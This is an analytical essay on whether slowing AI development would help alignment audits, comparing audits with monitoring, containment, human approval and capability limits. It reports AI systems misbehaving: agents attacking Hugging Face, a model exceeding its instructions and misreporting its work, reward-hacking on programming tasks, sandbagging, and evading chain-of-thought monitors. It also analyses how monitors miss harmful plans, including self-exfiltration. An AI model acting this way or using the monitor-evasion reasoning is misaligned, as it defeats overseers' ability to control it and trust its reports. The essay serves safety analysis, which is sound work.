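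The case for slowing development depends on whether a slowdown holds back capabilities more than it holds back audit research. Suppose the possible loss from a misaligned model, relative to the benefit, doubles every four months, while researchers halve the audit's miss rate every year. After a year, the loss is eight times as large and the miss rate has halved, so the expected loss from a model that passes is about four times as high.

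If developers took three times as long over each advance, the loss would double in a year instead of growing eightfold. The miss rate would halve in the same year, so the expected loss would stay level. But audit research might slow by the same factor, because it needs new models to study or more capable AI agents to do the work. The miss rate would then halve only once in the time the loss took to grow eightfold, as it would have without the slowdown. Both rates are invented, since nobody has measured how fast audits are improving.

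Anthropic recently delayed pretraining its next model (the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) from November to January, which gives a little evidence about how a developer uses extra time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and is reviewing its training data and tasks to improve alignment. Fixing security holes makes a model harder to steal or lose control of, but it doesn't make an auditor better at finding a hidden goal. Neither report gives a figure for any improvement in audits.

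In a later essay on slowing AI, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research because human researchers are too scarce and slow. He argues that it still matters how much time those systems have. This suggests slowing down most when models are already capable enough to be useful researchers. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, agrees in *How to pace the US frontier*. It is confident that aggressive slowing makes sense once companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its staff give median estimates for that point ranging from 2027 to 2030, and disagree about whether to begin aggressive slowing now.

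Waiting for that point is risky because governments may not recognise it in time, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI researchers may share the same mistakes. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to start with a moderate slowdown so that institutions learn how to run one.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A slowdown also delays any benefits of advanced AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that weighs such losses for people alive today. Bostrom argues that if safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, a delay of at most a few years is in their interest.

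On this reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks people face during that year. Carlsmith puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at 0.75%, and uses 0.1% a year for the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term future.

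The same test applies to audits. Suppose two years of delay raised detection power from 50% to 90%. With 10% of models misaligned and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned would fall from 5.5% to 1.2%, or about 2.2 percentage points per year of delay. If every misaligned model that passed caused a catastrophe, the delay would easily be worthwhile. If only one in ten did, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about 0.22 points per year, which is enough to justify the delay for someone focused on the long-term future but not for someone who counts only people alive today.

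The benefit of waiting shrinks as audits get better. Another year that raised detection power from 98% to 99% would lower the risk by only 0.12 percentage points, even if every misaligned model were catastrophic. A very poor audit is therefore a good reason to wait only if it is likely to improve. Bostrom makes the same point about AI risk in general, arguing that a long delay can be a mistake even if the initial risk is 99%, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

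Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations than Bostrom's analysis does, and thinks a well-coordinated world would wait several years. But he criticises people who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly waiting would reduce it. He also notes that other dangers may grow in the meantime, for example if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

### Can one country or company wait alone?

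These calculations assume that everyone waits. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to postpone its training run. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well have set Anthropic back, but it probably did little to slow the industry.

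The main objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei says US companies shouldn't slow down alone while Chinese companies are free to continue, according to The Indian Express. He puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. The AI Futures Project puts it at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms.

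On these estimates, the United States could gain about a year on its own, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for. To gain more time, it would need China's cooperation or a bigger lead. Amodei suggests widening the lead over the next three to five years, partly by limiting chip exports, and then negotiating. Anthropic has similarly argued that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if America defends its advantage in computing power. But this plan may be too slow for anyone who fears a catastrophic swarm within a year.

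The AI Futures Project doubts that racing would preserve America's lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after they build it. Slowing down while improving security could leave America further ahead than racing would.

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals must race. In a true arms race, each side would gain by rushing whatever the other did. But in his example, a country believes there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country should rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so the country should also hold back.

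This reasoning will restrain governments only if they believe in the danger. In September, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Carlsmith accepts that a government that dismisses the risk may race regardless of what its rival does.

Other critics worry more about their own government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow would protect today's leading AI companies from competition. Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulators, noting that the FAA can certify aircraft without building or controlling them. He worries more that an international slowdown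 would concentrate power in one project, or in one country strong enough to impose the slowdown.

### What a slowdown has to detect

Officials have less room to abuse a rule if it depends on something auditors can count. The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow American companies, three of which don't require anyone to judge a model's goals:

| Rule | What auditors check | How a company might get around it |
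|---|---|---|
| Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Whether any chips are training or testing new models | Prepare training data in advance |
| At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | How the company uses each share, and whether it publishes the results | Train on data from its customers' use |
| Only models that are at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which model did which work, and whether that work was AI research | Describe research as testing or safety work |
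| The risk of catastrophe must stay below a limit, such as 1% a month | How dangerous the company's models are, given its safeguards | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

The second rule requires publication because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety share to advance capabilities would pay for all of the work and then have to reveal the results to its competitors.

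Regulators would adjust these rules based on measured capability, which gives companies a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to expose this by training the models on research tasks. The AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise gives some support for this expectation, because a little training restored both sandbaggers' full performance.

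The fourth rule again relies on alignment audits, because assessors can't estimate the risk from a model without some view of its goals. The AI Futures Project still considers this the best rule if assessors can apply it well. It would reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, whereas the other three reward only slowness. But it is the easiest to abuse, because it would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

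A government that limited computing power only for pretraining could miss much of the progress in AI. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that many laws were written on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, although companies increasingly improve models by having them reason for longer before they answer.

Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing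 power could hold for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades without surveillance intrusive enough to be frightening in itself.

### A waiting period for new models

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a countable rule of this kind as one of five principles for US legislation. A developer that trained a substantially more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. The rule is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

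Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. In those 14 days, it may use the new model for safety and security research, once it has judged the model safe for internal use. An auditor would need to know when training ended and what work the model had done since, but not what the model's goals were.

How much the rule slows progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance, according to The Straits Times. If the newest model provided all of that help, going without it for 90 days would set the work back by about 45 days, and 14 days without it would set the work back by about a week. The actual delay would be smaller, because older models could still help.

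Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, as saying that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. That is a fair point, but the waiting period slows progress more as AI contributes more to research. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by about 81 days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

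The wait also gives auditors time. Six people, the number METR has at Anthropic, could work about 480 hours in 14 days and 3,000 in 90. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise had 240 hours for five models and still made serious mistakes. Even 90 days is too short to develop better methods, so auditors would have to rely on existing ones.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

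The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why he would find out if he were wrong. Whether he would find out depends partly on audits. Suppose Anthropic audits 12 models a year, and its audit catches 20% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Suppose also that 5% of its models are misaligned if its training methods work well, and half are if they work badly.

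Even if the methods work badly, auditors have a 55% chance of flagging no more than one model in the year. That result would look normal, because good methods produce it 85% of the time. If the audit caught 90% of misaligned models, bad methods would produce so few flags only about 0.5% of the time. An unreliable audit therefore makes Amodei's promise less likely to take effect in the situation it is meant for.

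Anthropic could make the promise more useful by naming the evidence that would change its mind. For example, a serious fault might reappear in records of everyday use after engineers thought they had removed it. A new audit method might find hidden goals in several models that earlier audits had passed. Or auditors might get steadily worse at finding planted faults as models became more capable.

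According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders' office says that several companies have indicated they would halt if AI became too hard to operate safely, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic's training delay, announced two months later, partly answers this criticism because the company acted without an incident to force it. However, the company didn't have to give up on building the model.

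### When should development resume?

A fixed delay, such as Amodei's waiting period, ends on a known date, which makes it easy to enforce and hard for officials to prolong for political reasons. But unless the agency extends it, the delay ends even if the auditors have learned nothing.

The alternative is to wait until audits, or safety measures more broadly, meet a stated standard. Amodei's fifth principle would let authorities block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of a standard set for its level of capability. Anthropic's delay loosely follows this approach, since the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But it hasn't said what would satisfy it, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has met its own standard.

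A standard for audits could use the same kind of blind test that an agency might use to rate evaluators. Before development resumed, auditors might have to catch 34 consecutive models with planted faults, enough to show a detection power of about 91%, while rarely flagging sound models. The test should include faults planted by the methods that auditors find hardest to detect, and auditors should repeat it whenever models become substantially more capable. Even then, passing would prove little about whether auditors can catch natural faults that models hide better than planted ones.

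If auditors can't meet the standard, the delay becomes a ban that nobody voted for, and officials would face pressure to lower the standard until companies could meet it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project expect something like this from Amodei's plan. They argue, Common Dreams reports, that scientists and regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models one by one would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

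Carlsmith also wants a standard for each new level of capability, but he warns against making it too demanding. If development could resume only after a formal proof of safety, the world might wait long after waiting had stopped being useful. He would also let regulators relax the standard if secret projects were catching up, since holding back the most careful developers would then achieve less. This flexibility is sensible, but it gives companies grounds to argue for a looser standard. Legislators could limit the problem by deciding in advance who may change the standard and on what evidence.

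An indefinite ban avoids the question of when to resume, at least at first. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years and the forced closure of companies that break it. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition covers both aligned and misaligned systems, so enforcing the ban requires capability tests rather than alignment audits. Those tests would need a clearer boundary than "a broad range of tasks".

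The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would then end even if audits had not improved. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced models below the limit would then need federal approval before deployment. Regulators would therefore still have to decide how far to trust an audit. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the newspaper thought it had little chance of passing Congress at the time.

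Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want an international treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They accept that this would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, but think racing ahead would be worse. Their position makes most sense for someone who expects alignment to take decades or thinks no audit of today's kinds of model will ever be good enough.

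Resuming development after such a halt would be harder than agreeing to stop. Carlsmith points out that a country applying to resume would have to show an international body how its models work, and its rivals might learn its secrets. Stopping requires countries to reveal much less. A treaty with no workable way to resume might therefore last until somebody broke it, and a sudden race could follow. Carlsmith also thinks governments are less likely to join a treaty with no serious plan for resuming.

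### Reasons to slow down even if audits were good

An accurate audit would show that a model does what its developer intends, but the developer might intend something harmful. A government could use an aligned model to seize power, and criminals could use one to design a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. Companies could introduce aligned models so quickly that many people lost their jobs before governments had prepared. Carlsmith thinks most of these risks strengthen the case for slowing down, though he is unsure about concentration of power, because some kinds of slowdown would make it worse.

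Some reasons for slowing AI development would remain even if auditors could detect every misaligned model. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei wants more time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

People can support the same slowdown for different reasons and then disagree about when to end it. Those who wanted time to improve alignment audits should be willing to resume development once the audits are good enough, but those who wanted better defences against biological attacks, or laws on who may control the most powerful systems, would have reason to wait until those were in place.

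## How far can safeguards and capability limits replace a reliable audit?

Developers already use models whose alignment nobody can confirm, and slowing the next generation would leave those models in use. A developer who relies on control-style safeguards has to show only that a model couldn't do serious damage before someone stopped it, even if it had hidden goals.

These safeguards take four main forms. Monitoring uses software, often another AI model, to watch what a model does and raise an alarm or stop it. Containment keeps the model in an isolated part of a computer network, for example without internet access. Restricted permissions limit which files, accounts and tools it can use. Human approval means a person must agree before the model takes certain actions.

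OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company strengthened the first three after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company isolated risky work from the internet, cut back standing permissions, and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Monitoring had previously focused on the work OpenAI considered most dangerous. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the attack. In July, however, it had not applied those safeguards where the agents were running.

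The tolerance formula shows how much a safeguard can make up for a weak audit. Suppose a misaligned model could do harm worth 999 times the benefit of a sound one, 10% of models are misaligned, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound models:

| Share of the harm that safeguards prevent | Highest tolerable risk of misalignment | Detection power the audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 99.1% |
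| 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 99% | 9% | 14% |

With excellent safeguards, a poor audit could be enough. But the table assumes that safeguards work as well on models that pass the audit as on those that fail, and a model that can hide a fault from auditors may also be good at hiding it from a monitor. If safeguards prevent only half of the harm from misaligned models that pass, the audit needs a detection power of 98.3%.

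### Long plans and single acts

A monitor that misses nearly every harmful step can still be useful, because a harmful plan may take many steps. Suppose the monitor catches each harmful step 5% of the time and a plan needs 50 of them. If the chances are independent, the monitor catches at least one step 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, of the time. It has a slightly better than even chance of catching one within the first 14 steps, which may leave time to stop the rest.

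The same monitor catches a single irreversible act only 5% of the time. On average, 19 such acts would succeed before it caught one.

Harms that take many steps include breaking into a well-defended network, setting up agents that keep running without anyone's knowledge, and corrupting a long research project. Giving a user instructions for a weapon, deleting the only copy of important data, or publishing a secret may take just one step. Some long plans become irreversible partway through. If a model needed 50 steps to copy itself to an outside computer and hide there, but the copy reached that computer at step 10, the monitor would have only a 40% chance of catching it in time.

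Human approval works better for single actions, provided they are rare. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and only ten are irreversible, a person can examine those ten carefully. This helps only if the person can recognise a harmful request. Most people could see the danger in deleting a backup, but even an expert might approve an experiment that a model had subtly sabotaged.

The 92% figure depends heavily on the chances of catching each step being independent. Suppose the monitor can't detect any step of half of all harmful plans, and has a 10% chance of catching each step of the others. It still catches 5% of harmful steps on average, but only about half of the plans.

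False alarms also add up over the steps of a task. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would interrupt 39% of harmless 50-step tasks. To interrupt fewer than 5% of them, it could flag only about one harmless step in a thousand. OpenAI warns customers that its monitors may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

Someone also has to respond to an alarm quickly. Inside the company, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something suspicious. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is easier to accept for one task than for a whole model. But software can do a lot of harm in an hour, so monitoring that relies on people to respond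 also needs containment to limit what the software can do before they act.

### Bumpers

A developer can also use imperfect checks to correct a model's training. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, compares this to bowling with bumpers along the gutters. A beginner's ball will probably veer off course, but it bounces off them and still reaches the pins.

Bowman's plan begins with ordinary training. At several points, auditors examine the model with many methods at once, such as reading its activations and questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, and the developer rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes it and tries again. Once the warning signs have stopped, the developer releases the model gradually and continues to monitor it. A new warning sign restarts the process. If the model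 keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes plans and explains why alignment seems so difficult.

Bowman's approach goes beyond control-style safeguards because he wants evidence of how well aligned the model is, and would add safeguards depending on what that evidence shows. He expects half a dozen well-made checks to catch any dangerous misalignment in models about as capable as human experts, but he wouldn't rely on any single check.

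How well several imperfect checks can replace a reliable audit depends on how much their misses overlap. If each of six checks misses half of misaligned models, and the misses are independent, only 1.6% of misaligned models get past all six. If a fifth of each check's misses are models that all six miss, about 10% do.

Bowman accepts that his approach largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety", because he expects capable models to arrive before anyone understands alignment well enough to make such arguments. But he thinks known techniques could detect dangerous misalignment before it did irreparable harm. As evidence, he says that essentially no case of naturally arising misalignment so far has clearly been beyond the reach of thorough testing. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the known cases would not include a fault that every test missed and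 that hadn't yet caused visible harm.

Bowman also proposes testing the whole set of checks together by having researchers who know all of them try to build a misaligned model that gets through. If they succeed, the checks need work, but he considers failure only indirect evidence of safety, because many possible misaligned models would remain untested.

### Does the correction repair the model?

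Retraining after a bad result may remove the fault or may only teach the model not to show it in that test, and the model passes next time in either case.

Suppose a training method produces misaligned models half the time, and the audit catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If a real repair lowered the share of misaligned models to 10%, a model that passed the audit would have a 1.2% chance of being misaligned. If a cosmetic repair left the share at 50% but taught misaligned models to hide well enough that the audit caught only 45% of them, that chance would be 37%.

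Rerunning a method until it produces a model that passes the same audit is also risky. If 90% of the models the method produces are misaligned, the one that passes has about a 49% chance of being misaligned. Repeated failures are evidence that the method is bad, so a pass after ten failures should be less reassuring than a pass on the first attempt.

Bowman recognises this danger and says each round applies some selection pressure against the checks. He thinks it plausible that a developer with a full set of excellent checks could run thousands of rounds without seriously weakening them. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of rounds might do serious damage to them. These are guesses, as he acknowledges, and they depend on how common misalignment is to begin with.

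His main protection is to fix the training that caused the problem. For example, engineers might find that an automatically graded exercise rewarded cheating, correct the grading and retrain the model from an earlier point. This only partly worked in his own example. Anthropic caught an early version of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks and adjusted its training, but the released model still took similar shortcuts.

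A developer can test a repair with checks that played no part in the retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fixed jailbreak tests that each drew half their prompts from an attacking model OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. Auditors could do the same for alignment by reserving some methods for testing repairs. If engineers have found the cause of a bad behavior, they should be able to predict which other bad behaviors the repair will remove.

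OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, and checked whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI had worked hard to teach Astra to respect security restrictions, so this may be a real improvement, but Astra also often recognises tests and may have behaved well for that reason. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

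OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. According to OpenAI's own summary, which thezvi quotes, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Misreporting, one of the faults that had stopped the previous release, therefore doesn't seem to have gone away completely.

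Developers can also damage a check by accident. OpenAI tries not to let the graders that score a model during training see its chain of thought, because a model penalised for admitting to bad intentions might learn to stop admitting to them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some graders had seen the chain of thought during the training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage. But the mistake could have weakened every later audit and monitor that relied on the chain of thought.

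### Monitors have the same problem as auditors

Someone has to measure a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate. When the AI Security Institute used a monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute still treats its counts as minimums, because the monitor may have missed cases that people also missed.

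Monitors have one advantage over audits, which is that they only need to recognise a harmful act, and the act may be obvious even when the model's goal is not. Developers can stop an agent from disabling a security system without knowing why it is trying to. But monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought or activations to decide whether an ambiguous act is harmful, and auditors use the same evidence. If that evidence becomes less informative, both get worse, which is a likely reason for them to miss the same problem.

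Until 2026, the chain of thought looked like one of the best sources of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitors that read it caught far more misbehaviour than those that saw only actions and final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from several rival companies, had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this might not last. They called it a "fragile opportunity" and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

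Researchers can measure the danger by testing how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its intentions either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time. OpenAI published its findings under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

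Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable and show a large change from one model to the next. The figure for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable with Astra's because it comes from longer passages, which are harder to control.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests with such instructions, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

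OpenAI also found that when a task is hard enough that Astra has to reason in writing, it doesn't seem able to hide that reasoning inside innocent-looking text. However, fewer tasks now require written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. The estimate for Sol was under 4 minutes.

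Monitors can compensate by watching what a model does. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw Astra's actions did much better than those that saw only its reasoning, and the most sensitive monitor with access to both missed almost nothing. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that monitors with access to everything also do significantly worse on Astra than on Sol across most output lengths. Results therefore vary a good deal with the monitor and the task.

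Extra evidence can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which the AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of cases or explained the result. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

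These changes make it harder to interpret good results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, the monitor flagged roughly half as many cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. Astra misbehaved about half as often if the monitor was equally good at catching both models, but about as often as Sol if the monitor was only half as good at catching Astra. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the number of flags.

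### Limiting what a model can do

A capability limit makes a misaligned model less dangerous without anyone having to find the fault. It also helps against people who would misuse an aligned model. Developers have four main options:

| Limit | What someone has to measure | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous knowledge from training | Whether the model can still recall or work out what is missing | The model finding the information elsewhere |
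| Restrict who can use an ability | How often other people get past the restriction | Harm by approved users or by the model itself |
| Build narrower systems | What the system can do outside its intended task | Harm from the intended task |
| Cap general capability | The most the model can do with good tools and instructions | Harm from models below the cap |

A developer could limit what a model knows by leaving research on making viruses more dangerous out of its training data. Users can't persuade a model to reveal something it never learned, so this could be more robust than training it to refuse. Testers can ask the model about the missing subject, but they also need to know whether it can work out what was left out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that comes close to measuring this. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics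 and asked a model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. A model that did well couldn't have remembered the answers, so it might also be able to reconstruct some of what a developer had removed.

How much usefulness a model loses under capability limits depends on how easily the developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Leaving out a few methods for altering viruses might do little harm to the model's other knowledge of biology. The ability to attack software would be much harder to remove, because finding a flaw to exploit takes many of the same skills as finding one to fix.

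OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity features. Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave full access to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI plans to admit more defenders once it is confident the model behaves as intended.

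The ability still exists in the public version, so the restriction depends on how reliably the model refuses. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. Someone with ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get past the refusals at least once 59% of the time. Real attackers would also have to get past classifiers and account checks, so that figure overstates their chances against the whole system.

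Restricting users does not stop a misaligned model from misusing its own abilities. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger, both inside and outside the company, and uses alignment training and monitoring against it. The company's staff work with the least restricted versions, so limits on public release protect least against accidents like the one in July.

A narrower system could avoid some of this danger. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need access to an email account or a company's passwords. Testers would still need to check that it hadn't learned other abilities in training, and that nobody had connected it to tools that made it more general. A narrow system offers no protection if its task is itself dangerous, such as finding software flaws. Customers would also lose the convenience of one model that does many jobs, which is much of what AI companies sell.

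A cap on general capability covers dangers nobody has thought of, but it gives up the most benefit. It also needs a wide margin, because experts can misjudge how soon a model will cross a threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the AI Security Institute spent five months building its simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, and its fastest run cost about $50. The institute says these results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

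Like capability triggers, these limits depend on measuring ability, which is usually easier than measuring intent. Testers can give a model better tools, clearer instructions and more time, and take its best result.

This advantage disappears if a model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If a developer had set a limit at 80%, Astra would have appeared to be below it. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Nobody has shown that Astra sandbags without being told to.

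A capability limit therefore still needs something like an alignment audit, but the auditor only has to rule out deliberate underperformance rather than every kind of hidden goal. The kind of training that restored the sandbaggers' performance in the AI Security Institute's exercise may help.

### What safeguards cost and how long they last

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Monitors also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, and cybersecurity defenders lose time waiting for access to restricted models. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a commercial reason to loosen the restrictions.

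Keeping a model's reasoning readable also costs money. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research showing that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes out little of its reasoning. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same work, so a company under pressure to cut prices has reason to choose the more powerful one.

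Competition could make this worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

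The most serious objection to relying on safeguards is that they weaken as models become more capable, which is when people need them most. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does, although monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

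Containment has a similar problem. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The barriers around a model are also software, so a model with this ability might find flaws in them too.

OpenAI answers that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so safeguards will improve along with capabilities. That is plausible for finding and fixing software flaws, since engineers can check whether a repair works. It is less convincing for monitoring, because a model may fail to notice misbehaviour by another model with similar training. OpenAI itself says that its monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". Bowman limits his plan to models of roughly human ability, because models far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get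 past the checks in ways no human tester had imagined.

Safeguards that don't depend on recognising bad behaviour are likely to last longest. A model without internet access can't attack a distant hospital, however well it hides its intentions, unless it first finds a way out. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. But a customer who wants an agent to book travel or maintain a website has to give it that access, so this protection is easier to keep during training than in everyday use.

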